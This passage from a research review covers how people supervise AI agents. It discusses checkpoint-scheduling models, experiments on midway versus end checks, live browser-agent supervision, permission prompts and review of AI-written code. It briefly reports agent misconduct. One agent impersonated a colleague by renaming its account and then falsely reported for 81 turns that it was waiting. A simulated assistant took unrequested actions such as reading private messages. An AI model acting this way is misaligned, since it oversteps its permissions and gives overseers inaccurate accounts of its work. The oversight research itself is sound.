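- V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end with the best choice of later checkpoints, or in other words the smallest T(j, k) for any later step k, with V(N) = 0;
- Fₘ is the probability that step m is the first wrong one;
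- dₖ is the time to inspect step k during diagnosis;
- xₘ is the time to tell the agent how to correct step m;
- rₖ is the time the agent takes to redo step k.

The user always spends cⱼ on the check. If everything is right, only V(j) remains. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects the steps up to m and corrects step m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. Only the first m − 1 steps then count as verified, because the agent may get the redone steps wrong again. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

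The formula assumes that people always notice something is wrong when they check a faulty state, and that every step before a passed check is correct. In practice, someone who misses an error at a checkpoint may never look at that part again, just as a programmer may not return to a section of a diff after marking it as reviewed.

### A two-step task

This example assumes a two-step task in which each confirmation, inspected step and redone step takes one unit of time. It leaves out correction time because every error needs correcting under any schedule. Each step has accuracy p, and the user follows one policy throughout.

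If only one step remains, the user confirms it. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, and the user inspects it, waits for the agent to redo it, and is back where they started. The expected cost E therefore satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p)(1 + 1 + E), so E = (3 − 2p) / p.

A user who checks after each step goes through this twice, at a cost of 2E.

A user who checks only at the end faces a cost S, and there are two ways to find an error. If step 1 is wrong, they inspect one step, the agent redoes two, and they start again. If step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong, they inspect two steps, the agent redoes one, and only step 2 remains. Therefore

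S = 1 + (1 − p)(1 + 2 + S) + p(1 − p)(2 + 1 + E).

| | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E, one step remaining | 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |
| Check after each step, 2E | 2.67 | 8.0 |
| Equation for checking only at the end | S = 1 + 0.1(3 + S) + 0.09(3 + 1.33) | S = 1 + 0.5(3 + S) + 0.25(3 + 4) |
| Check only at the end, S | 1.69 / 0.9 ≈ 1.88 | 4.25 / 0.5 = 8.5 |

The better policy depends on accuracy because a midway check saves time only if there is an error. For each attempt at the two steps, checking after step 1 adds one unit of time for an extra confirmation if step 1 is right, with probability p. It saves one unit if either step is wrong, with probability 1 − p², because the agent avoids redoing step 2 or the user avoids inspecting step 1. At an accuracy of 0.9, the check adds 0.9 units on average and saves 0.19. At 0.5, it adds 0.5 and saves 0.75. The two policies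 take the same time when p + p² = 1, at an accuracy of about 0.62.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou, Roy and colleagues then asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with checkpoints placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had different content, but the error came at the same point in the run. The errors came from real runs, such as one in the shopping task where the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Everyone also did one trial without an error, so they couldn't assume that every run had one.

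Between checks, participants saw only a loading symbol and the words "Agent is working". At a check, they could open a screenshot of any step and mark the first wrong step.

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time with midway checks | Time with end check only | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 225 s | 273 s | 17% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 216 s | 233 s | 7% |
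| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 265 s | 314 s | 16% |
| All tasks | | | 228.86 s | 264.70 s | 13.54% |

*The end-check times for single tasks follow from the reported savings. The overall times are not simple averages of the three tasks, but averaging them gives a similar saving of about 14%.*

With midway checks, people spent more time confirming, but 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less waiting for the agent to redo steps. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people only had to consider the latest steps.

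The average saving would probably be smaller in real use, because the comparison seems to cover only trials with an error. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of runs would have no error, and midway checks would only slow those down. But some real runs would have several errors.

Most participants preferred midway checks (39 of 48, or 81%), while 7 preferred the end check. Also, 81% agreed that midway checks reduced errors, but Zhou, Roy and colleagues measured time and didn't report how many errors people overlooked with either schedule. The agent paused during every check, so nobody had to read its output while it was still working, and the time saved may not carry over to live supervision without planned pauses.

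### More reliable agents and longer tasks

*When Should Users Check?*, whose first version appeared in October 2025, used step accuracies from agents of that year. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when step accuracy was 70% or less. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end was best.

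Tasks are also getting longer, however. For an agent that rarely makes errors, a simple approximation shows how the two trends interact. Checking every g steps costs c/g per step in confirmations. An error falls on average about halfway between two checks, so diagnosing and redoing cost about (1 − p)(d + r)g/2 per step. The total is lowest when

g = √(2c / [(1 − p)(d + r)]).

The simulated image-editing task had c = 10, d = 3 and r = 10 seconds. The best gap between checks is about 4 steps at 91% accuracy and about 12 steps at 99%. The gap is only three times as long at 99%, although the agent makes errors a ninth as often. At that accuracy, a 16-step task needs only the final check, but a 200-step task needs about 16 checks. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which includes reports from users of AI agents, cites an OpenAI finding that a person intervened at least once in more than half of successful tasks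 lasting four to eight hours.

If all steps are about equally reliable, the number of checks matters more than their exact position. Zhou, Roy and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs for each of many schedules with randomly placed checks, and the best of these took only slightly longer than their own schedule. If some steps are riskier, the model's schedule has more checks around those steps.

The model includes only time, so an email sent to the wrong person counts the same as a badly cropped photo if both take equally long to redo. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that every check gets the user's full attention. But in a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

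### Early, middle and late errors

The effect of midway checks on time depended heavily on where the error was. They reduced time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for middle ones, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

The times from the simulated image-editing task help explain this. Suppose a task has 12 steps and one error, and the agent gets it right the second time. The table compares a single check at the end with checks after steps 4, 8 and 12.

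| Error at step | End check only: confirm + diagnose + redo | Three checks: confirm + diagnose + redo | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 + 6 + 110 = 136 s | 40 + 6 + 30 = 76 s | 60 s |
| 6 | 20 + 18 + 70 = 108 s | 40 + 6 + 30 = 76 s | 32 s |
| 11 | 20 + 33 + 20 = 73 s | 40 + 9 + 20 = 69 s | 4 s |

*Each total includes a second confirmation after the correction and leaves out the first run and the correction itself.*

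If the error is at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. If the error is at step 11, the agent redoes two steps under either schedule, and the user has found nothing in the earlier checks. For middle and late errors, midway checks did worse in the experiment than in this calculation. The shopping task was too short to have middle errors, so the three measured percentages also come from different mixes of tasks.

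Real agents often go wrong early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and mark where the error that led to the failure began. In the 88 runs from the main collection, the error began a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. People had already labeled the decisive mistake in those runs. The AI's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases and earlier than theirs in 42%. Wang and colleagues report that *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs with labels finalized by human annotators, also found that errors began early and became visible late.

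In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Instead of looking for Turner in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A check right after the message could have saved most of the run's 22 minutes. Someone would still have had to change the account name back, because repeating a step doesn't undo its effects on other systems.

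But an early error can't always be detected when it begins. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Only 32 of those runs had that evidence when the error began. In the other 36, a checkpoint at that moment would have come too soon to catch the error, unless the user knew something that wasn't in the record.

Early errors can be hard to locate even in a finished run. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a program that looks for the decisive error in a coding agent's trace. The program found the right step in 19% to 26% of cases when the error was in the first fifth of the run, and in 54% to 57% when it was near the middle. When it was wrong, it usually picked a later step, because a flawed plan often isn't visible until the agent acts on it. People may do better than this program, but they face the same difficulty. The errors in the 48-person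 experiment showed up in the screenshots, so the 29% saving applies to early errors that people can see.

### Expecting the agent to correct itself

Participants in the eight-person study failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where what counted as wrong was debatable, for instance when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong and went through the steps, but overlooked the first error. The agent had carried on after that error, and participants said they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

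They had the complete record, so neither speed nor missing information explains these three misses. They may have applied a stricter criterion, treating a wrong move as harmless because the agent could still correct it. This could be a bigger problem at a midway check, when the agent does still have time to correct itself.

Agents catch many of their own mistakes, but not reliably. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten command-line agents and found that their own checks exposed 61% of wrong solutions on average. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. If a user sees an error and leaves it to the agent, the agent would therefore miss it in about four cases out of ten, and more errors would remain if the agent failed to fix some of those it noticed.

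The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied look worse. In 88% of the runs with evidence against the error, no agent acted on it. Some agents noticed that they were going in circles and made a new plan, but kept the mistaken belief behind the problem. This sample can't show how often agents recover, though, because it leaves out runs that succeeded after a correction. *Atria Dawn* reports what users said about the most serious difficulty in each task. People helped the agent past 76% of the 588 difficulties, and the agent recovered by itself from 23%. Users may remember difficulties better when they had to step in.

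### Experiments that count missed errors

Checkpoints could help people catch more errors just by making them look more often. If someone notices 70% of errors on each look, and the looks are independent, they miss 30% after one look and 9% after two. But a defect with no obvious signs may be just as hard to notice the second time, and someone who has already approved the steps may check the result less carefully.

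*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) reports one of the few experiments on staged checking that recorded missed errors. Eighteen people who regularly analyze data used three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo. One version solved the whole task at once. Another worked in three phases, showing its assumptions, then its plan and then its code. The third worked in small steps and let the user check and edit each one. The researchers altered the data so that the assistant always made mistakes unless the user stepped in. When a participant declared a task finished with an error still in it, the experimenter gave a hint.

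Participants needed a hint in 31 of 108 tasks, even though they knew it was their job to find the mistakes. They needed 13 hints with the one-go version, 10 with the phased version and 8 with the stepwise version. This trend favors checking in steps, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each version covered only 36 tasks, and confirming a difference as large as 13 versus 8 would take more than 160 tasks per version. The phased and stepwise versions also had extra tools for exploring the data, which could have helped people find errors. Participants found it easier to verify the results with those two versions, and one felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step.

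*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) compared automatic execution with user approval of every step. The 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or buying currency. Those who approved steps could let an action go ahead, give feedback or choose a different action. When nobody had edited the plan, 53% of tasks ended correctly with step approval and 54% without it.

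Step approval clearly improved accuracy in one task, although the average doesn't show it. In that task, about a trip to Japan, the assistant had a good plan but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of people got a correct result with automatic execution, and only 23% did when they approved each step. In three tasks that the assistant usually got right on its own, accuracy was 6 or 7 percentage points lower with step approval. Those drops may be due to chance, but they could also have occurred because people changed correct actions.

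After each task, participants also said whether they trusted the outcome. Their answers matched its correctness 65% of the time if they had approved the steps and 66% if they had not, so going through a run step by step did not make them better judges of the result. The assistant was much weaker than current agents, though, and may have made different kinds of mistakes.

No later experiment appears to have varied the timing of checks and counted the errors people caught. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested whether users correctly judge a finished run, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find errors in traces faster but not more accurately. Neither compared checking at different times. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) plan to compare continuous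 monitoring, pauses before important decisions and review at the end. They intend to measure how well developers identify, understand and influence an agent's decisions, along with the effort and rework involved, but they have not yet run the study.

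## Experiments on intervening while the system works

In some experiments, the agent paused at planned points and waited for a check. In others, it kept working unless someone stepped in, or it asked for a decision at particular moments. Most of these studies measure only one or two of three things: whether people noticed a problem, whether they acted in time, and whether they got a better result.

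### Four ways to oversee a browser agent

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on the live web. The strategies differed in delegation structure (roughly, how the user and agent divide the work and decisions) and in engagement level (roughly, how closely the user is involved).

The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred.

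An invented example shows why the two effects need separate measurements:

| | Runs with a problematic action | Share the user corrects | Runs that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervision | 40 of 100 | 50% | 20 |
| Better plan | 20 of 100 | 50% | 10 |
| More alert supervision | 40 of 100 | 75% | 10 |

A better plan and a more alert supervisor give the same result in the last column, so an experiment that recorded only that column couldn't distinguish them. The results for plan-based strategies resemble the second row more than the third. But a plan may prevent the obvious problems and leave the subtle ones. If users then corrected the same share of problems as before, they would have become better at supervising, because the remaining problems are harder, even though the correction rate stayed the same.

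Participants' accounts suggest that whether they intervened depended partly on recognizing that a risky moment needed their judgment. A stop button doesn't help someone who thinks the agent is filling in an ordinary form. No strategy was rated best on every measure, and the clearest differences between situations were in how much people trusted the agent.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

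Dark patterns are interface designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites modeled on popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. They didn't know the study was about manipulation.

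The supervised runs were recordings. Participants could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting the video play, or skip it if they disagreed. They could therefore reject a run, but they could not correct the agent and have it continue.

Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 tasks, but in four of those everyone avoided the manipulation either way. In ten tasks people did better when supervising, and in two they did worse.

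The recordings may explain part of this gain. When Operator did the same tasks without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns, and in the other five it stopped to ask the user. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, someone who simply let the video play would have avoided all 11. The five tasks in which it asked are a better test of the supervisors:

| Manipulation | Avoided when alone | Avoided when supervising |
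|---|---|---|
| Setting that is already selected | 4 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Confusingly worded question | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Pressure to disclose information | 3 of 12 | 5 of 10 |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 4 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| Disguised information | 2 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| All five | 18 of 55 (33%) | 29 of 55 (53%) |

*Counts worked out from the published percentages.*

Supervisors did better on four of the five, but the groups were small and supervisors still fell for nearly half the manipulations. The gain may also come from the agent's requests for confirmation. Participants almost always examined an action when asked to confirm it, but otherwise tended to accept the agent's choices until something unexpected happened.

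Supervisors also noticed manipulation less often, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often ended a run as soon as the agent did something odd, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a dark pattern without recognizing it. In signal detection terms, this looks like a greater readiness to object rather than better discernment. The drawback is that ending a run leaves the task undone. Every website in the study had a dark pattern, so the results can't show how often the same caution would have stopped a sound run.

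Tang and colleagues also tested five other agents without supervisors, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced these, so the agents' success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The difficulties people had are more likely to have lasted, since some products still show an agent's messages and its browser side by side.

### Divided attention on a split screen

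The supervisors saw a text panel with the agent's plan next to a view of its actions on the page. Most shifted their attention between the two, and some relied on the plan alone. Eight supervisors described switching between them, and often missed actions because the page changed quickly.

Suppose an agent takes a step every 5 seconds and describes each one in 12 words. An observer who reads 4 words a second spends 3 seconds on the description, which leaves 2 seconds to find the right part of the page and check the result. If the agent fills in four fields during that step, the observer will probably check one or two at most. Unlike the vigilance decrement, these missed checks can occur in the first minute of a run.

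Neither panel is enough by itself. A person who reads only the text will miss an action that doesn't match it, as when another agent clicked July 9 but listed the date as July 4. Watching only the page can hide a mistake that involves doing nothing. In one of the solo runs, an agent noted in its reasoning that a box for sharing information was already checked and concluded that it could leave the box alone. The page didn't change, so only the reasoning would have revealed the mistake as it happened.

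Operator's text mostly listed actions without giving reasons. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out what the agent is trying to do leaves users less time to check the page.

Following the agent also narrowed what people looked at, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. Four participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and overlooked manipulative claims about other products. Two inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags but later went back to the website and thought they might be too small. A live observer checks whether the agent is carrying out its choice properly and can forget to consider other choices.

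The evidence for both problems comes mainly from observation and interviews. All the supervisors used the same split screen, so the study can't show how many manipulations they would have caught with another layout. Tang and colleagues suggest moving the agent's reasons onto the page itself, for example as highlights next to the relevant item. Someone could test this by showing the same recorded runs in both layouts.

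### Choosing among alternatives in generated code

A programming assistant called HILDE lets the programmer see and change some of the model's choices. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HILDE*, call the method human-in-the-loop decoding, where decoding means picking each token from the model's list of possible next tokens. HILDE shows a short completion, often a few lines, which the programmer can revise before asking for the next piece of the program, so the programmer isn't approving tokens as they stream.

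It works as follows:

1. A model writes a completion, and HILDE keeps the most likely alternatives at every position.
2. For each alternative, the model writes a preview of how the line would continue.
3. A second model explains how each preview differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters.
4. HILDE highlights in red the few tokens where an alternative would significantly change what the program does.
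5. If the programmer selects an alternative, the model rewrites everything after it. HILDE generates ten versions of the rest and keeps the one most similar to the original, so that a small choice doesn't change more code than necessary.

The third step is there because a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what needs checking. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If a model hesitates equally between two names for a variable, H is 1 bit, although either name would work. If it gives 99% to a common but insecure function and 1% to a safer one, H is only 0.08 bits. Highlighting by entropy alone would mark the harmless choice and ignore the dangerous one. HILDE therefore adjusts the probabilities for importance before it calculates the entropy. Anaya González and colleagues also cite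 an earlier study in which highlighting the model's uncertainty, with no alternatives to choose from, gave programmers no advantage.

HILDE's developers tested it with 18 programmers, mostly students. Each completed two short tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. Security mistakes, such as storing passwords with a weak method, were easy to make in these tasks, but the instructions didn't mention security.

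| | HILDE | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the final code, per person | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Deliberate security repairs, all participants | 30 | 12 |
| Time before accepting a completion | 76 s | 36 s |
| Time per task | 515 s | 396 s |

The 31% drop in vulnerabilities is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the studies of opinions or confidence, this one counted faults in the finished product, so any new vulnerability a programmer introduced by choosing a worse alternative would have raised HILDE's count. The difference in total task time was just short of statistical significance.

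One participant saw a highlight on `scanf`, a C function for reading input that can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. They read that `fgets` limits the number of characters and switched to it. Another participant, using the ordinary assistant, vaguely remembered that `scanf` was unsafe and looked through alternatives, some of them safer, but still accepted an insecure completion.

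The ordinary assistant also let participants choose from up to five complete versions of the code, so choice alone doesn't explain the benefit. HILDE differed in pointing to a particular decision, explaining the options and offering more varied ones. For storing passwords, the ordinary assistant suggested only one method, which was insecure, while HILDE listed stronger ones. Every participant who used the ordinary assistant left that weakness in the code.

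Programmers are still likely to miss a fix that isn't on the list. In a task about restricting access to one folder, none of the HILDE users protected the program against links that lead outside the folder, though one person using the ordinary assistant did after consulting outside documentation. Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with either assistant, although the code they wrote with HILDE still had 2.67 vulnerabilities per person.

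### Being asked to decide

In the lecture *co-active ai-assisted programming*, Polikarpova (2026), a co-author of *HILDE*, says a programmer needs two separate things, awareness of the decisions behind the code and a way to steer them. In Polikarpova's example, a coding agent presents a plan for moving data to a new database, and the programmer approves it because it looks fine. The agent then writes a query that nearly works but would use a lot of resources to run. The programmer had control over the plan but was not aware of the decision that mattered.

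*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, an assistant that asks yes-or-no questions before it writes any code. In one example, a programmer is restricting who can see what in software for reviewing conference papers. Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, which reminds the programmer to hide authors' names from reviewers as well. Watching an agent write the code would have shown the programmer this decision among many others, whereas the question singles it out. Aporia stores each answer in a list and writes tests for it, so the programmer can later check the finished code against the same decisions.

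Fourteen programmers used both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent. With Aporia, their understanding of the program matched the code more closely, which should help them notice when code does something they didn't intend. But Aporia combines the questions with a lasting record and automatic tests, and any of the three could have improved their understanding.

Asking people for permission doesn't always make them careful, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts showed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people blocked a larger share of unwanted actions with a different kind of prompt. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, shopping and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond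 them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| | Approve every action | Decide only what a model flags | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones and only 6% of the necessary ones, so they weren't clicking at random. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. Unrequested actions were also common, at 7 in 18. People would probably block a smaller share of them if they were as rare as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

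In the second group, a model approved 8 necessary actions by itself, and 7 of the 10 remaining prompts concerned unrequested actions. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Filtering out routine prompts saved some time but apparently didn't make people more critical of the rest.

People in the third group could set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized.

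Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake either. Thirty of the 34 people who made every decision let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found the call useful. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of unrequested actions. Because every group made decisions through prompts, the study can't show whether people would have caught more or fewer of these actions by watching the assistant work.

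### Live viewing, better plans or forced decisions

According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studies of Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI found that agents performed better with human involvement than alone. These systems combine several kinds of help. Cocoa and Magentic-UI include joint planning, and CowPilot prompts the user for help when it gets stuck. The better results could therefore have come from the planning or the requests for help, even if users gained nothing from watching.

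User involvement in planning can also do harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* found that users could repair flawed plans, but that their changes made the plans worse in some tasks. Taking part in planning and execution increased their mental workload and made them less confident in their decisions. An experiment has to measure plan quality separately, because a bad edit made before the run could make a useful supervisor look ineffective.

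Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, offer a way to measure what an intervention achieves. They tested AI models as supervisors of other AI agents in a simulated online shop. A program restores the shop to its exact state before a chosen step and replaces the agent's action with the supervisor's. The agent then continues by itself, five times. The program also repeats the agent's original action and lets it continue five times, as a placebo. The score is

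repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts after the new action and in one of five after its original action, the score is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, the supervisor would get credit for successes that came from just trying again.

Canale and Soulis used this score for both live supervision and diagnosis afterwards. Live supervisors saw a run unfold and could replace one action, such as a refund or an email, just before it took effect. They didn't know whether the run would fail, and some runs were sound, so false alarms counted against them. For diagnosis, the models saw a whole failed run, knew it had failed and could change any step.

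GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but the weakest of five live supervisors, with a gap of 14.5 points on the same runs. A model that can explain a failure afterwards isn't necessarily good at preventing it. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the diagnosing models also knew the outcome and had more steps to choose from. When the researchers forced a strong model to make its correction at the last step of a failed run, its score fell by 17.1 points, so changing only the final action was often too late. These experiments don't measure human attention, because an AI supervisor receives each step as text and doesn't have to look back and forth between two panels.

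The same method could work with people. Researchers could take recorded runs, some with a planted mistake, and form eight groups by independently varying whether people see the plan first, whether they watch the run, and whether the interface shows them a question at the critical step. If people who get the question do equally well with and without watching, the benefit comes from the question. If watching helps people who get no question, live viewing is useful on its own.

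Because the runs are recorded, seeing the plan could help people only by letting them know what to expect. To find out whether a plan also prevents mistakes, the researchers would have to rerun the agent with and without the person's edits. The interface would also have to show questions at correct steps, because questions that appeared only at mistakes would reveal where the mistakes were.

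## Experiments on reviewing finished work

People miss a large share of the errors in finished AI output, even though they can take as long as they like to review it. None of the experiments below had a comparison group that watched the AI produce the same output, so a low catch rate in review doesn't show that watching would do better. The experiments do show which errors reviewers tend to miss and which kinds of help make a difference.

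### What finished output makes possible

A reviewer of finished work can reread a difficult sentence without falling behind new output. Test results are also easier to interpret once the work is complete, because a failure then means that either the code or the test is wrong. While an agent is still working, a test may fail only because the agent has not yet written the missing part.

A reviewer can also compare parts that are far apart, such as the order function and the tax report in the earlier example.

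All of this takes effort, and the reviewer has to know what to reread, test or compare.

### Judging a single line of code

Programmers can struggle to check even one line of code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Language models had written the assertions to describe what the functions should return, and about half were wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but flagged only 49% of the wrong ones.

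The programmers also flagged 26% of the correct assertions, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. By comparison, readers who judged Paape and Vasishth's contradictory passages had a sensitivity of 1.2 to 1.4. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, each listed once. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion flagged it, hardly more than the 8% who flagged the correct assertion for the same function. The function's description included two examples, but neither had duplicates in the first list, so reviewers had to think of such a case themselves. Programmers also rejected correct assertions,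 as 82% did for a function about matching parentheses.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. These comments didn't improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). People were 54% accurate with these incomplete comments and 63% accurate without a comment. That difference may be due to chance, but people were reliably less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones.

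Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they made 50 such judgments. Twelve relied at least partly on intuition, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. People did better when they could compare the assertion with the function's description clause by clause.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people review a coding agent's finished work. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, asked an agent to write functions for what looked like a fitness studio's software. The agent put its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, ask the agent questions and run a set of automated tests. They could submit a function only when it passed the tests, but were told in the instructions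 that the tests covered only the basics.

Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. Every round included each of these conditions once:

- In the correct condition, the agent's code met all the requirements and passed the tests.
- In the silent-defect condition, the code broke a less obvious requirement but still passed the tests.
- In the visible-failure condition, the code failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem.

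Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Show the status of each machine | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
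| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The defect in the first task was a `<=` where the code needed `<`, so a class ending at 10:00 counted as overlapping with one starting at 10:00. The study can't show whether more people would have noticed the error if they had watched the agent write it.

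With so much variation, the 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. That figure alone also does not measure sensitivity, because the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code.

The six beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy, but their participants only had to judge a line of code, while the programmers in this study also had to repair the defect.

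### Where the checks went wrong

Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each check got:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant made any extra check | 65 |
| Check addressed a requirement of this particular task | 40 |
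| Check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

*Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at the requirements.*

The biggest loss was between the second and third stages. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants who produced evidence of a defect usually recognized it (30 of 35).

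The billing task shows why a general check often isn't enough. Suppose a member's bill can contain charges, cancellations and refunds, and the faulty code ignores the refunds:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total | Exposes the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charge of 30 | 30 | 30 | No |
| A charge of 30 and a canceled charge of 20 | 30 | 30 | No |
| A charge of 30 and a refund of 30 | 0 | 30 | Yes |

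*The amounts are invented.*

The second test is sensible and specific to the task, but it checks for the wrong risk. Someone could run it ten times with different amounts and grow more certain each time that the code works.

Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds but recognized far more of the defects in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions performed. One participant said an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap in the tasks. This feedback may have helped, but so may practice. People at work also rarely have reason to suspect that someone has planted errors.

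### Confidence, time and pauses

Participants who missed a silent defect were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). A team would therefore learn little about which code to check again by asking its programmers how sure they were.

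Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The sixteen who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they resolved the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's answers, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others.

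People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. They went without typing for 62% of that time on resolved defects and 43% on missed ones. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing for resolved defects and 2.5 for missed ones, compared with about 4 and 3 minutes of typing, so most of the extra time on resolved defects was spent without typing.

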